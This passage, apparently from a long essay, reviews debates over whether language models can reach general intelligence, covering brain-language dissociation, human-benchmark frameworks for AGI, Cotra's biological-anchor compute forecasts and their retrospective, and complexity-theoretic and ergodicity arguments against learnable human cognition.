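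An experiment shows that a model can learn about the world behind its data. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves almost every time, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could work out from its internal activity which squares were occupied and by whose pieces. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to match. Othello is an easier case than ordinary text because its moves fully determine the board, while ordinary text leaves much of the world unstated.

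rollofthedice2 makes the general point well: separate areas in the brain do not imply separate information. The *Nature* review gives this reply some support, because it describes language as a powerful tool for passing on cultural knowledge and a critical source of information for learning about the world. If children learn so much through language, a machine might learn a lot from it too. But children already have some ability to think when they start using language, and a network has to acquire that ability from the same text.

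The second step is also out of date. The McGovern Institute still describes ChatGPT and Claude as trained entirely on text, but many models now also learn from images and through reinforcement learning, so they no longer just imitate what people write. Riley could reply that most of their ability still comes from text, as Byrnes thinks. Supporting that claim would require evidence about how LLMs learn, which brain scans do not provide.

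Riley adds that people who lose language can still think, but if you remove language from an LLM, nothing is left. The blogger answers that nothing is left of a brain without neural activity either. Text is what an LLM learns from and its usual input and output, so removing it is more like cutting off all of a person's senses and movements than like giving them aphasia.

In the essay's last argument, which has little to do with neuroscience, Riley says he thinks that scientific revolutions begin when people become dissatisfied with existing ideas, and that an AI has no reason to be dissatisfied with its training data. The blogger replies that Einstein built on the ideas of Maxwell, Lorentz and others, and that such dissatisfaction comes from noticing where existing reasoning seems to fail and is not a free-standing emotion. The sociologist Collins makes a more careful version of the argument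 in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers make new discoveries in closed settings, such as games with fixed rules or data that people have already cleaned, but thinks that genuine scientific discovery also requires belonging to a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems. If he is right, AI lacks membership of a scientific community, and the separation of language from thought in the brain has no bearing on whether it could join one.

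### What the neuroscientists conclude about LLMs

The *Nature* review mentions LLMs only briefly, mostly as tools for studying how the brain processes language. The linguist Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and several colleagues discussed them at length in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), which distinguishes two kinds of skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" and not "is". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. In the brain, formal competence depends on the language network, while functional competence draws on many other areas as well.

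Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs were surprisingly good at formal competence and patchy at functional competence. They warned against assuming that a system that writes fluently must also think well. That part of their case helps Riley, but they also warned against assuming that a system that reasons badly has not mastered language. They left open the possibility that LLMs could acquire functional competence, though they thought this would often take specialised training or connections to other software, and perhaps separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, which might develop during training. Developers have since added a great deal of specialised training and software, so the judgment that functional competence was patchy applies to models that are now several generations old.

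Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues later looked for such mechanisms in 18 LLMs, using the test that neuroscientists use on people. They found units that responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Disabling these units badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while disabling randomly chosen units did not. In some models but not others, they also found counterparts to the brain's networks for reasoning and for understanding other people. So training can produce something like the brain's division of labour without anyone designing it in, though not consistently. No one knows whether an LLM needs that division to reason well.

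Kean is also cautious and suggests that comparing LLMs with the brain might offer useful ideas for future models, a much weaker conclusion than Riley's.

### What text might leave out

Riley made a better argument in a follow-up post, which rollofthedice2 quotes. He uses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. People know how to ride a bicycle or play an instrument but cannot easily explain how, so written language is a large but limited record of what they know.

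This idea can support a stronger argument than the one in the essay. Human thought uses a lot of information that people rarely write down, either because they cannot put it into words or because their readers already know it. A network trained only on text, however much, would then lack the abilities that depend on this information. The *Nature* review provides some support. Fedorenko and colleagues explain the ambiguity of ordinary language by pointing out that it lets speakers leave out what listeners can already work out. The most basic facts about the physical world may therefore be among the easiest to leave unsaid.

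The blogger answers that a reader can infer what riding a bicycle involves from a detailed enough description. That is true, but knowing what riding involves is not enough to stay upright. Experiments are needed to find out how much a learner can infer, and two studies have begun to test this.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people who had been blind from birth about the appearance of animals. Their answers largely agreed with those of sighted people about size, shape and skin texture, but not about colour, even though sighted people find colour the easiest of these to describe in words. The blind participants seemed to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, more than from remembered descriptions. So inference can make up for much missing experience, but not all of it. The participants also had touch, hearing and a lifetime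 of moving around, which a text-only model lacks.

Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) tested language models more directly by comparing the models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that don't depend on the senses or movement, further off on sensory qualities, and furthest off on qualities involving movement, such as which part of the body one uses for an action. Models that had also learned from images did better on the visual qualities. One would expect this pattern if text leaves out some of what people learn through their bodies. But a model could rate words differently from people and still reason well about the things those words name.

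A more decisive experiment would train one model on text alone and another of the same size on the same text plus video or a robot's experience. If the argument is right, the second model should do much better at tasks such as predicting whether a stack of boxes will fall, and more text should not close the gap. If the gap kept shrinking as the text-only model grew, the information would have been in the text. The experiment would support a conclusion about general intelligence only if the second model were also better at planning, mathematics or finding hidden rules, which are closer to what the people with aphasia could still do.

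## Using people as a yardstick for abilities and computing power

Byrnes and Riley both rely on an account of how human thinking works. A more modest position is that scientists know too little about the mind to design a machine from it, but enough to compare machines with people. Psychologists have tested human abilities for more than a century, and neuroscientists can roughly estimate how much computation a brain does. Tests of ability might show whether a machine has reached AGI, and estimates of the brain's computation might indicate when developers will have enough computing power to build AGI.

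### A profile of ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this position to abilities. They use research on human cognition to list ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

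Under their proposal, researchers would give an AI system a range of tasks for each faculty. They would keep the tasks private so that test questions or answers don't end up in a model's training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. A large sample of adults, all with at least an upper secondary education, would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the researchers would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The result would be a profile of ten percentages. A single average would hide the difference between a system that is mediocre at everything and one that reasons brilliantly but cannot learn.

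One example is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Most people would not meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real proportion would be higher because human abilities tend to be correlated.

Burnell and colleagues say they are agnostic about mechanism, and mostly they are. For memory, for instance, they ask only how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. They don't test short-term and long-term memory separately, because that division may be specific to the human brain. They also accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines.

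The list of ten faculties is less neutral, because it comes from studies of people. The paper hypothesizes that a system with a significant weakness in any of them will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. If AGI means matching the human range of abilities, a system that lacks one of the ten is by definition not AGI. Whether a machine needs human-level metacognition to run a company is a separate question, and the paper acknowledges that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

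Tools also make abilities harder to measure, because a system that looks up a historical date online is demonstrating search rather than memory. But Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They propose deciding case by case whether to allow tools, and giving the human volunteers the same ones. They present profiles only for hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

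### A single score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It scores real systems on a list of abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from patterns in people's scores on many different tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and many narrower ones within them.

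Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning and 4 for working memory. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which requires continual learning. These scores cover only models from October 2025 and earlier, and developers have since released several stronger generations.

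In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scored 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would get 9 points from those two abilities, and Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. The definition already rules such a system out, since it could never reach 100. But the objection counts against using the total score to measure how close a system is to AGI. A score of 90 could mean that a system is slightly weak everywhere, or that it lacks one ability nobody knows how to provide.

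The two frameworks list different abilities, although both start from research on human cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues list mathematics, general knowledge and speed separately, while Burnell's group treats knowledge as part of memory and leaves speed out of its ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell's group also makes social cognition a separate faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include understanding what people think as one item under reasoning. So research on human abilities helps researchers choose what to measure, but doesn't determine exactly which abilities belong on the list.

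They also disagree about workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a machine has the underlying abilities that people have, so they distrust broad tasks that it might complete by compensating for a weakness. Suppose a system stores nothing in its network but keeps excellent files and consults them when it needs them. If it can do everything a person with a good memory can do, marking it down means assuming that AGI requires a particular way of remembering. If the files fail in some situations, the test should include those situations.

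### The general factor and what it leaves out

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, *g*. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i*, measured relative to the average, is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

where λ is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and *e* is everything specific to that test, including luck. If *g* is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between two of them is the product of their λs. Tests with λs of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56.

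The correlations are well established, but they do not show that *g* is a single thing in the head. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without it. If the mind has thousands of small, independent processes and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests will share about half of the processes they use and correlate at about 0.5, although no process is general. The correlations therefore fit theories with and without *g*, and even the people behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory disagreed about it. John Carroll put *g* at the top of the hierarchy of abilities, but John Horn did not believe in it.

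Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objects on different grounds, telling Scientific American that IQ tests are snapshots of a culture's values and conditions. Schoolchildren now pass calculus classes that would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but he does not think this makes them more intelligent than their ancestors. On his view, a test built around a well-educated adult of the 2020s partly measures what schools teach in that decade.

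For AI, the more serious problem is that these factors describe differences between people. Factor analysis, the statistical method for finding them, cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Nearly every healthy adult can remember in the evening a conversation from that morning, so an easy test of this would show no differences and yield no factor. Machines may lack the abilities that psychologists had little reason to test because people rarely lack them. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by including very easy questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

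A machine can also have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. A large vocabulary is a good sign of reasoning ability in a person, because people who reason well tend to pick up more words, but an electronic dictionary contains every word and can't reason. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and zero for reasoning on the Hendrycks scale, a combination that would be hard to find in an educated adult. Melanie Mitchell writes in Scientific American that a machine with a good score on a human test may not be able to do what a person with that score could. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that evidence from people cannot show whether an adapted test measures the same property in a machine. To find out, researchers would have to check whether machines with higher scores also do better at the work the test is supposed to predict.

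Researchers can also look for factors in the machines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses results from many tests to place models on a single scale of capability, much as *g* does for people. Such a scale is useful for following progress, but it has the same limitation. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on a capability index run by the research group Epoch AI, but according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it led on mathematics and not on software engineering. Models may also do well on many tests because their developers had more computing power and data. The common factor would then be the developers' resources, not a component inside the model.

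### How much computing power a brain suggests

Researchers have also used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AI needs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He expected computers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, by about 2010. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1999 Moravec moved the date to 2040, and in about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the same method to predict the late 2020s.

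Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a much more thorough estimate for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He used four methods. One is to count signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each carries a signal roughly once a second. If imitating each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, the total is roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Another method estimates the computing power needed to imitate a part of the brain whose function engineers can approximate, such as the retina, and scales that up to the whole brain. A third calculates how much computation the laws of physics allow with the energy the brain uses. The last compares how quickly brains and computers move information.

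According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. He put the chance that 10^21 would not be enough at less than 10%. Both estimates assume the right software, which might be very hard to write, and neither shows that a machine needs this much computing power. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, already performs about 10^15 simple operations a second, but it would still need the right program to be a mind.

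Developers now produce AI programs by training them, which takes far more computation than running them once. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, which would raise world economic growth roughly tenfold. Transformative AI is not quite the same as AGI, because a collection of narrower systems might have that effect, but the two are close enough that people usually discuss forecasts of them together.

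Her main estimates use the formula

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*C* is the total number of operations in training, and *F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience. *P* is the number of parameters in the model, and *KP*^α is the number of lessons it needs. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how long each lesson must last before it's clear whether the model did well. A prediction of the next word can be checked almost at once, but finding out whether someone has learned a new profession may take a year.

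Cotra illustrates this with a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She gives it 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 operations a second and lessons of one hour. With *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, it needs about 6.5 × 10^10 lessons, so

$$C \approx 10^{11} \times 3600 \times 6.5\times10^{10} \approx 2\times10^{25}$$

That is about the amount of computation that GPT-4 later took, although OpenAI spent it on other things.

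She assumes transformative AI will need about 10^16 operations a second, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she thinks human designs are probably less efficient than evolution's. She is most uncertain about the horizon. She thinks the AI may have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution selected for this ability over whole lifetimes, so a single lesson might last months or years. But she also suggests several ways short lessons might be enough. For instance, skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones.

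She combined three versions of this calculation with three other biological comparisons:

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Similar to a brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for worse design | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Lessons of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | About as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with lessons of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
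| Medium horizon | Lessons of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Lessons of hours to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Byrnes's estimate of about 2 × 10^22 is lower than all of them, but it assumes an algorithm that nobody had. Cotra combined the weighted estimates with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to arrive at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the essayist Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*.

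Later accounts disagree about the figure for evolution, so it is worth going back to the original. Cotra takes about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons. She assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment and that a typical one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10^4 operations a second. The product is

$$10^{16}\times10^{21}\times10^{4}=10^{41}$$

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, also give 10^41 for her estimate, and calculate an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 10^45, which is 10,000 times too high. The error doesn't affect the retrospective's argument, which doesn't use the number again. Ahuja and Schmidt mention a bigger doubt that they could not resolve, which is whether to add the computation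 needed to simulate the animals' environment.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues that the date of AGI depends on three things, and that ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. One is how much computing power people will have, which forecasters can extrapolate. Another is how fast knowledge of cognition and algorithms will advance, which is much harder to predict. The last is how much computing power AGI takes at each level of that knowledge, which he thinks we know almost nothing about.

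On this view, the brain is one point on an unknown curve relating design knowledge to computing power. Engineers who know more or less than evolution "knew" will need a different amount than the brain uses. Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough designer could match the brain with fewer operations. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do more efficiently one after another. He also estimates that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. These arguments make it very plausible that a more efficient mind is possible, but they don't show when anybody will find one, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that they do.

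Cotra addressed the problem by estimating the computing power training would need with 2020's algorithms, then lowering that requirement as algorithms improved. But this still means guessing both the height of Yudkowsky's unknown curve in 2020 and its slope.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the method as a way to set limits on the date, which is its best use. Someone who doubts every anchor may still find it hard to believe that AI would take much more computation than evolution did. But a limit on computation limits the date only if computing power keeps growing and developers can find a training process that uses it well.

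### What the forecast got wrong

By early 2026 there were five years of data. Alexander, drawing on a comparison by John Crox that used Epoch AI's figures, found that the main error was in the growth of effective compute, not in the anchors. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing only about 1.3-fold. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, with 3.6-fold from more computation and 3.0-fold from better algorithms.

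Cotra said openly that she had researched this part of the model least. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold gain each year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work directly on a task that no system could yet do. Alexander points out that image recognition was by then an easy task with few improvements left, while the most advanced AI still had room for many.

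A simple calculation shows how much this mattered. If training needs to grow by *n* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and effective compute grows *r*-fold a year, the wait in years is

$$t=\frac{n}{\log_{10} r}$$

GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 operations in 2020, and reaching 10^35, just above Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, means closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

| | At the assumed 3.6-fold growth | At the measured 10.7-fold growth |
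|---|---|---|
| Time to close twelve orders of magnitude | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |
| Effect of a tenfold error in the training requirement | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| Effect of a tenfold error in the brain's speed, using Cotra's formula | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |

Starting from 2020, the dates are about 2042 and 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. The last row is larger because, in her formula, a faster brain implies a model that performs more operations per second and also has more parameters, which require more training data. A tenfold increase in both *F* and *P* multiplies the total by 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63.

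The mistake about growth moves the date by almost ten years. At the assumed growth rate, the estimate of the brain's speed would have to be wrong by a factor of about a thousand to move it as much. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress cuts the wait from 21.6 years to about 13. So Carlsmith's remaining uncertainty about the brain is not trivial, but a better figure for the rate of algorithmic progress would have helped more.

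A critic of the retrospective replied that Alexander had judged the anchors too favorably. Alexander had argued that the highest and lowest ones roughly cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible estimate. Averaging reduces error when several methods measure the same thing and each is a little off, but the anchors are rival hypotheses about what training has to achieve. If the true one is missing from the list, no weighting of the others can make up for it. The critic thought the evolution anchor should have made people suspicious of the whole list, because most of the computation it counts happened in worms that had nothing to do with the origin of human intelligence.

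That criticism of the average is sound. The medians in Cotra's table span thirteen orders of magnitude, a difference of 23 years at the growth rate she assumed and almost 13 at the measured rate. Most of this uncertainty is about how a machine has to learn, so a perfect measurement of the brain's speed would hardly reduce it. The point about worms is weaker, because it applies to an anchor that Cotra included as a high-compute extreme and gave a weight of 10%.

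The two sides also disagree about whether the change of method Yudkowsky expected has happened. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer before they answer, which takes more computation during use and not only in training. The critic thinks this is just the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Alexander thinks it is too small, and others add that long reasoning soon requires too much computation. Either way, a forecast based only on training computation will miss these improvements.

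Alexander's case against the short-horizon anchor is less convincing. He rules it out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and are now moving on to tasks that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a lesson in *training*, not the length of a task the trained system can finish. If models that learned mainly from short lessons now complete long tasks, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, which requires less computing power. Cotra had suggested that short-horizon skills might carry over in this way.

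No one has tested the target of 10^35 either. The data confirm how fast effective compute has grown, but no one will know how much transformative AI requires until somebody builds it. When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's version of the model, the result was AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this fits current opinion, but current opinion may be partly based on the same trends.

Even the growth rate is hard to estimate. Epoch AI finds that the training computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions the usual estimates of three- to fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the improvement at 16- to 60-fold a year for matching a capability another model has already reached. Combined with the measured growth in raw computation, those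 rates would close the gap of twelve orders of magnitude in five to seven years. But matching a capability is probably easier than reaching it first, so those rates are likely too high for forecasting the first AGI.

Algorithmic progress is progress in knowing how to build AI, and Yudkowsky had named that knowledge as one of the things forecasters could not predict. The computing power AGI needs also falls each time researchers find a better method, so measuring the brain cannot give a fixed figure for it. Another study of how fast the computing power needed to train language models was falling would probably have improved the 2020 forecast more than a better measurement of the brain.

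## Arguments that human cognition cannot be reproduced by machine learning

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power assume that an achievable amount of computation would be enough to build AGI. Two groups of researchers reject that assumption. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a form of computation, but argue that learning to reproduce it from data would take an astronomical amount of time. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that nobody can obtain the mathematical models that a generally intelligent machine would have to run.

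### Learning to behave like a person

The argument from computing time starts with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and has much better data than any real engineer. Each example in the data is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person did in it. For instance, *s* might be a conversation so far and *b* the next remark. Dr. Ingenia can collect as many pairs as necessary from the true distribution of human behaviour, *D*, without errors or bias, and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

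A string of *n* zeros and ones describes each situation. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*, so the fraction is the success rate of choosing at random. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learning method doesn't have to work every time, but the same limit applies to its chance of working. *K* is the available memory.

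This standard is very low. Suppose that a situation is a piece of text 1,000 bits long, the behaviour is choosing the next word, and 500 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would be sensible choices. Choosing at random would succeed 1% of the time. If a program had to beat chance by 1/*n*², a success rate of 1.0001% would be enough. According to van Rooij and colleagues, even this is infeasible for realistically complex situations.

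### The proof

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. If the time grows like 2ⁿ instead, even moderately large problems take too long to solve. At *n* = 300, *n*³ is 27 million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Many problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. For example, someone choosing from 300 possible dinner guests might have to meet a long list of conditions, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". A computer can check a finished guest list almost instantly, but there are 2^300 possible lists. Problems whose answers are quick to check make up a class called NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in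 NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but this is unproven. Results about NP-hard problems, including the one in this section, depend on that belief.

To show that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues link it to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source supplies pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. Either some short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which. It sounds easy, because the two cases are so different, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

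1. Suppose that a fast learning method, *M*, solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give *M* the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if each *x* were a situation and each *y* a person's behaviour. *M* returns a program.
3. Test this program on new pairs. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If a perfect short program exists, *M* will almost certainly return at least one program that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, nothing that *M* returns will do so either. The best score therefore reveals which case is true.
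5. So *M* would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. Therefore *M* cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They extend the result to language, reasoning and perception, which they consider just as open-ended as the whole mind. They also think engineers cannot avoid the problem by building a mind in parts, because a quick way to build the parts and combine them would also be a quick way to build the whole.

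### Why the proof does not cover human behaviour

The mistake is in step 2. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) points out that *M* only had to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it data unrelated to people. A method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on such data. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026.

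The proof does work if *M* must learn from any distribution that a computer can sample in reasonable time, and Guerzhoy notes that the appendix requires *M* to succeed "regardless of the distribution". Under that requirement, however, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

Suppose that situations are random strings of 128 bits and the behaviour always copies one particular bit, but the learner does not know which. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so after 20 examples the chance that any of the 127 wrong ones survives is about 1 in 8,000. Now suppose instead that the behaviour is one bit of a modern cipher's output, produced from the situation and a secret 128-bit key. A short program can still compute this bit, but without the key, nobody knows how to predict it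 for a new situation noticeably better than chance, short of trying an enormous share of the roughly 3 × 10^38 possible keys. A method that could learn every behaviour that a short program can compute would have to break the cipher. There is probably no such method, but a learner can still find the copied bit.

Guerzhoy makes the same point with pictures. If the proof showed that human behaviour is unlearnable, the same mathematics would show that the labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, are unlearnable too. Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. He adds that the proof would also rule out learning to sort pictures into bright and dark, which requires little more than averaging. Similarly, the dinner problem is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition mentions at most two guests, because each decision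 then forces others.

So the important question is whether human behaviour is more like the cipher or the copied bit. It has a lot of structure. For example, chess players obey the rules, and writers mostly follow the grammar of their language. If people's actions were as unpredictable as a cipher, nobody could guess what a friend was about to say, and psychologists would have no regularities to study.

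According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. That restriction doesn't help much, because a computer can also efficiently sample the cipher's output, or nonsense that no person would write.

The paper itself contains a better defence. It treats human thinking as general enough to carry out any computation with pen and paper, so people can run a cipher by hand, and data on human behaviour would include ciphers. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the working, and is no longer a natural one if they leave out something essential, such as a secret key. It is also unclear whether people run arbitrary algorithms or only ones that somebody has already written down. In any case, a fair test of human-like behaviour would give the machine whatever the person had,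 since the cipher is easy to run with the key and people cannot predict its output without it either.

Applying the theorem to human behaviour alone raises a more basic difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues guarantee Dr. Ingenia that a suitable program exists. For any single distribution, a "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program would therefore solve the problem at once. A problem of this kind can be hard only when the same method has to handle many possible distributions. Nobody knows which program to print for human behaviour, but that doesn't prove that finding it is computationally hard.

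### Children and evolution

Children are also hard to reconcile with the idea that human behaviour is unlearnable. A child starts with what its genes provide and, after some years of experience, behaves like a person. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, the child's brain is a learning method, and the theorem is supposed to cover all of them. Children have the advantage over Dr. Ingenia that they can ask questions and try things out, but an AI could do that too.

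Most cognitive scientists assume that human mental abilities are tractable. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that brains are finite, so a process that would take millions of years, or more particles than the universe contains, cannot be how people think. Van Rooij and colleagues' model of thinking allows for this assumption. But learning also happens in the brain, so by the same reasoning it must be tractable too.

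A defender could answer that evolution did the hard part when it produced the child's brain. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions or the Earth was exponentially lucky. Evolution cannot have succeeded by trying every possibility. The 10^41 operations that Cotra estimated for all nervous systems since the first neurons would cover every combination of only about 136 yes-or-no choices. We cannot rule out luck, because only a lucky planet would have inhabitants to discuss it. But luck could explain only the brain that children start with, because the billions of children who have since learned to behave like people cannot all have been lucky.

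Engineers still have to find an inductive bias good enough for AGI. Every learner has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a good enough bias for AGI. Byrnes thinks that the brain has one and that LLMs do not. Either could be right, but the theorem provides no evidence for either claim.

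Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AIs fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem, which is hard to believe. In the next-word example, random guessing would succeed 1% of the time, while current LLMs produce a sensible word almost every time. Strictly, this does not refute the theorem, which is about how performance changes as situations become ever more complex. Their answer to anyone impressed by an AI's human likeness is "you are not testing it critically enough". Careful tests do find many differences between AIs and people, but AGI doesn't have to make human mistakes. A system that learned by trial and error to do all the cognitive work people do would be AGI, even if it behaved oddly.

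The paper's argument is stronger against claims that AGI is inevitable. Nobody has a learning procedure that provably leads to AGI, and Guerzhoy agrees. But most forecasters do not claim to have one. They extrapolate from trends, and a forecast can be reasonable without a proof.

### Systems that are not ergodic

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in the 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so Landgrebe and Smith argue that no amount of computing power will reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can model adequately. They think nobody can adequately model any complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They count people as complex systems, and argue that mathematicians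 can model parts of them for limited purposes, but not the whole.

The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. Let *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on be the successive values of some quantity in a single run. The process is ergodic with respect to that quantity if their average gets ever closer to *E*[*X*], the average over many runs:

$$\frac{X_1+X_2+\cdots+X_m}{m}\ \longrightarrow\ E[X]\quad\text{as } m \text{ grows}$$

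Rolling one die for years gives the same average, 3.5, as rolling millions of dice at once. A process is non-ergodic if the long-run average of a single run does not exist or differs from the average over many runs.

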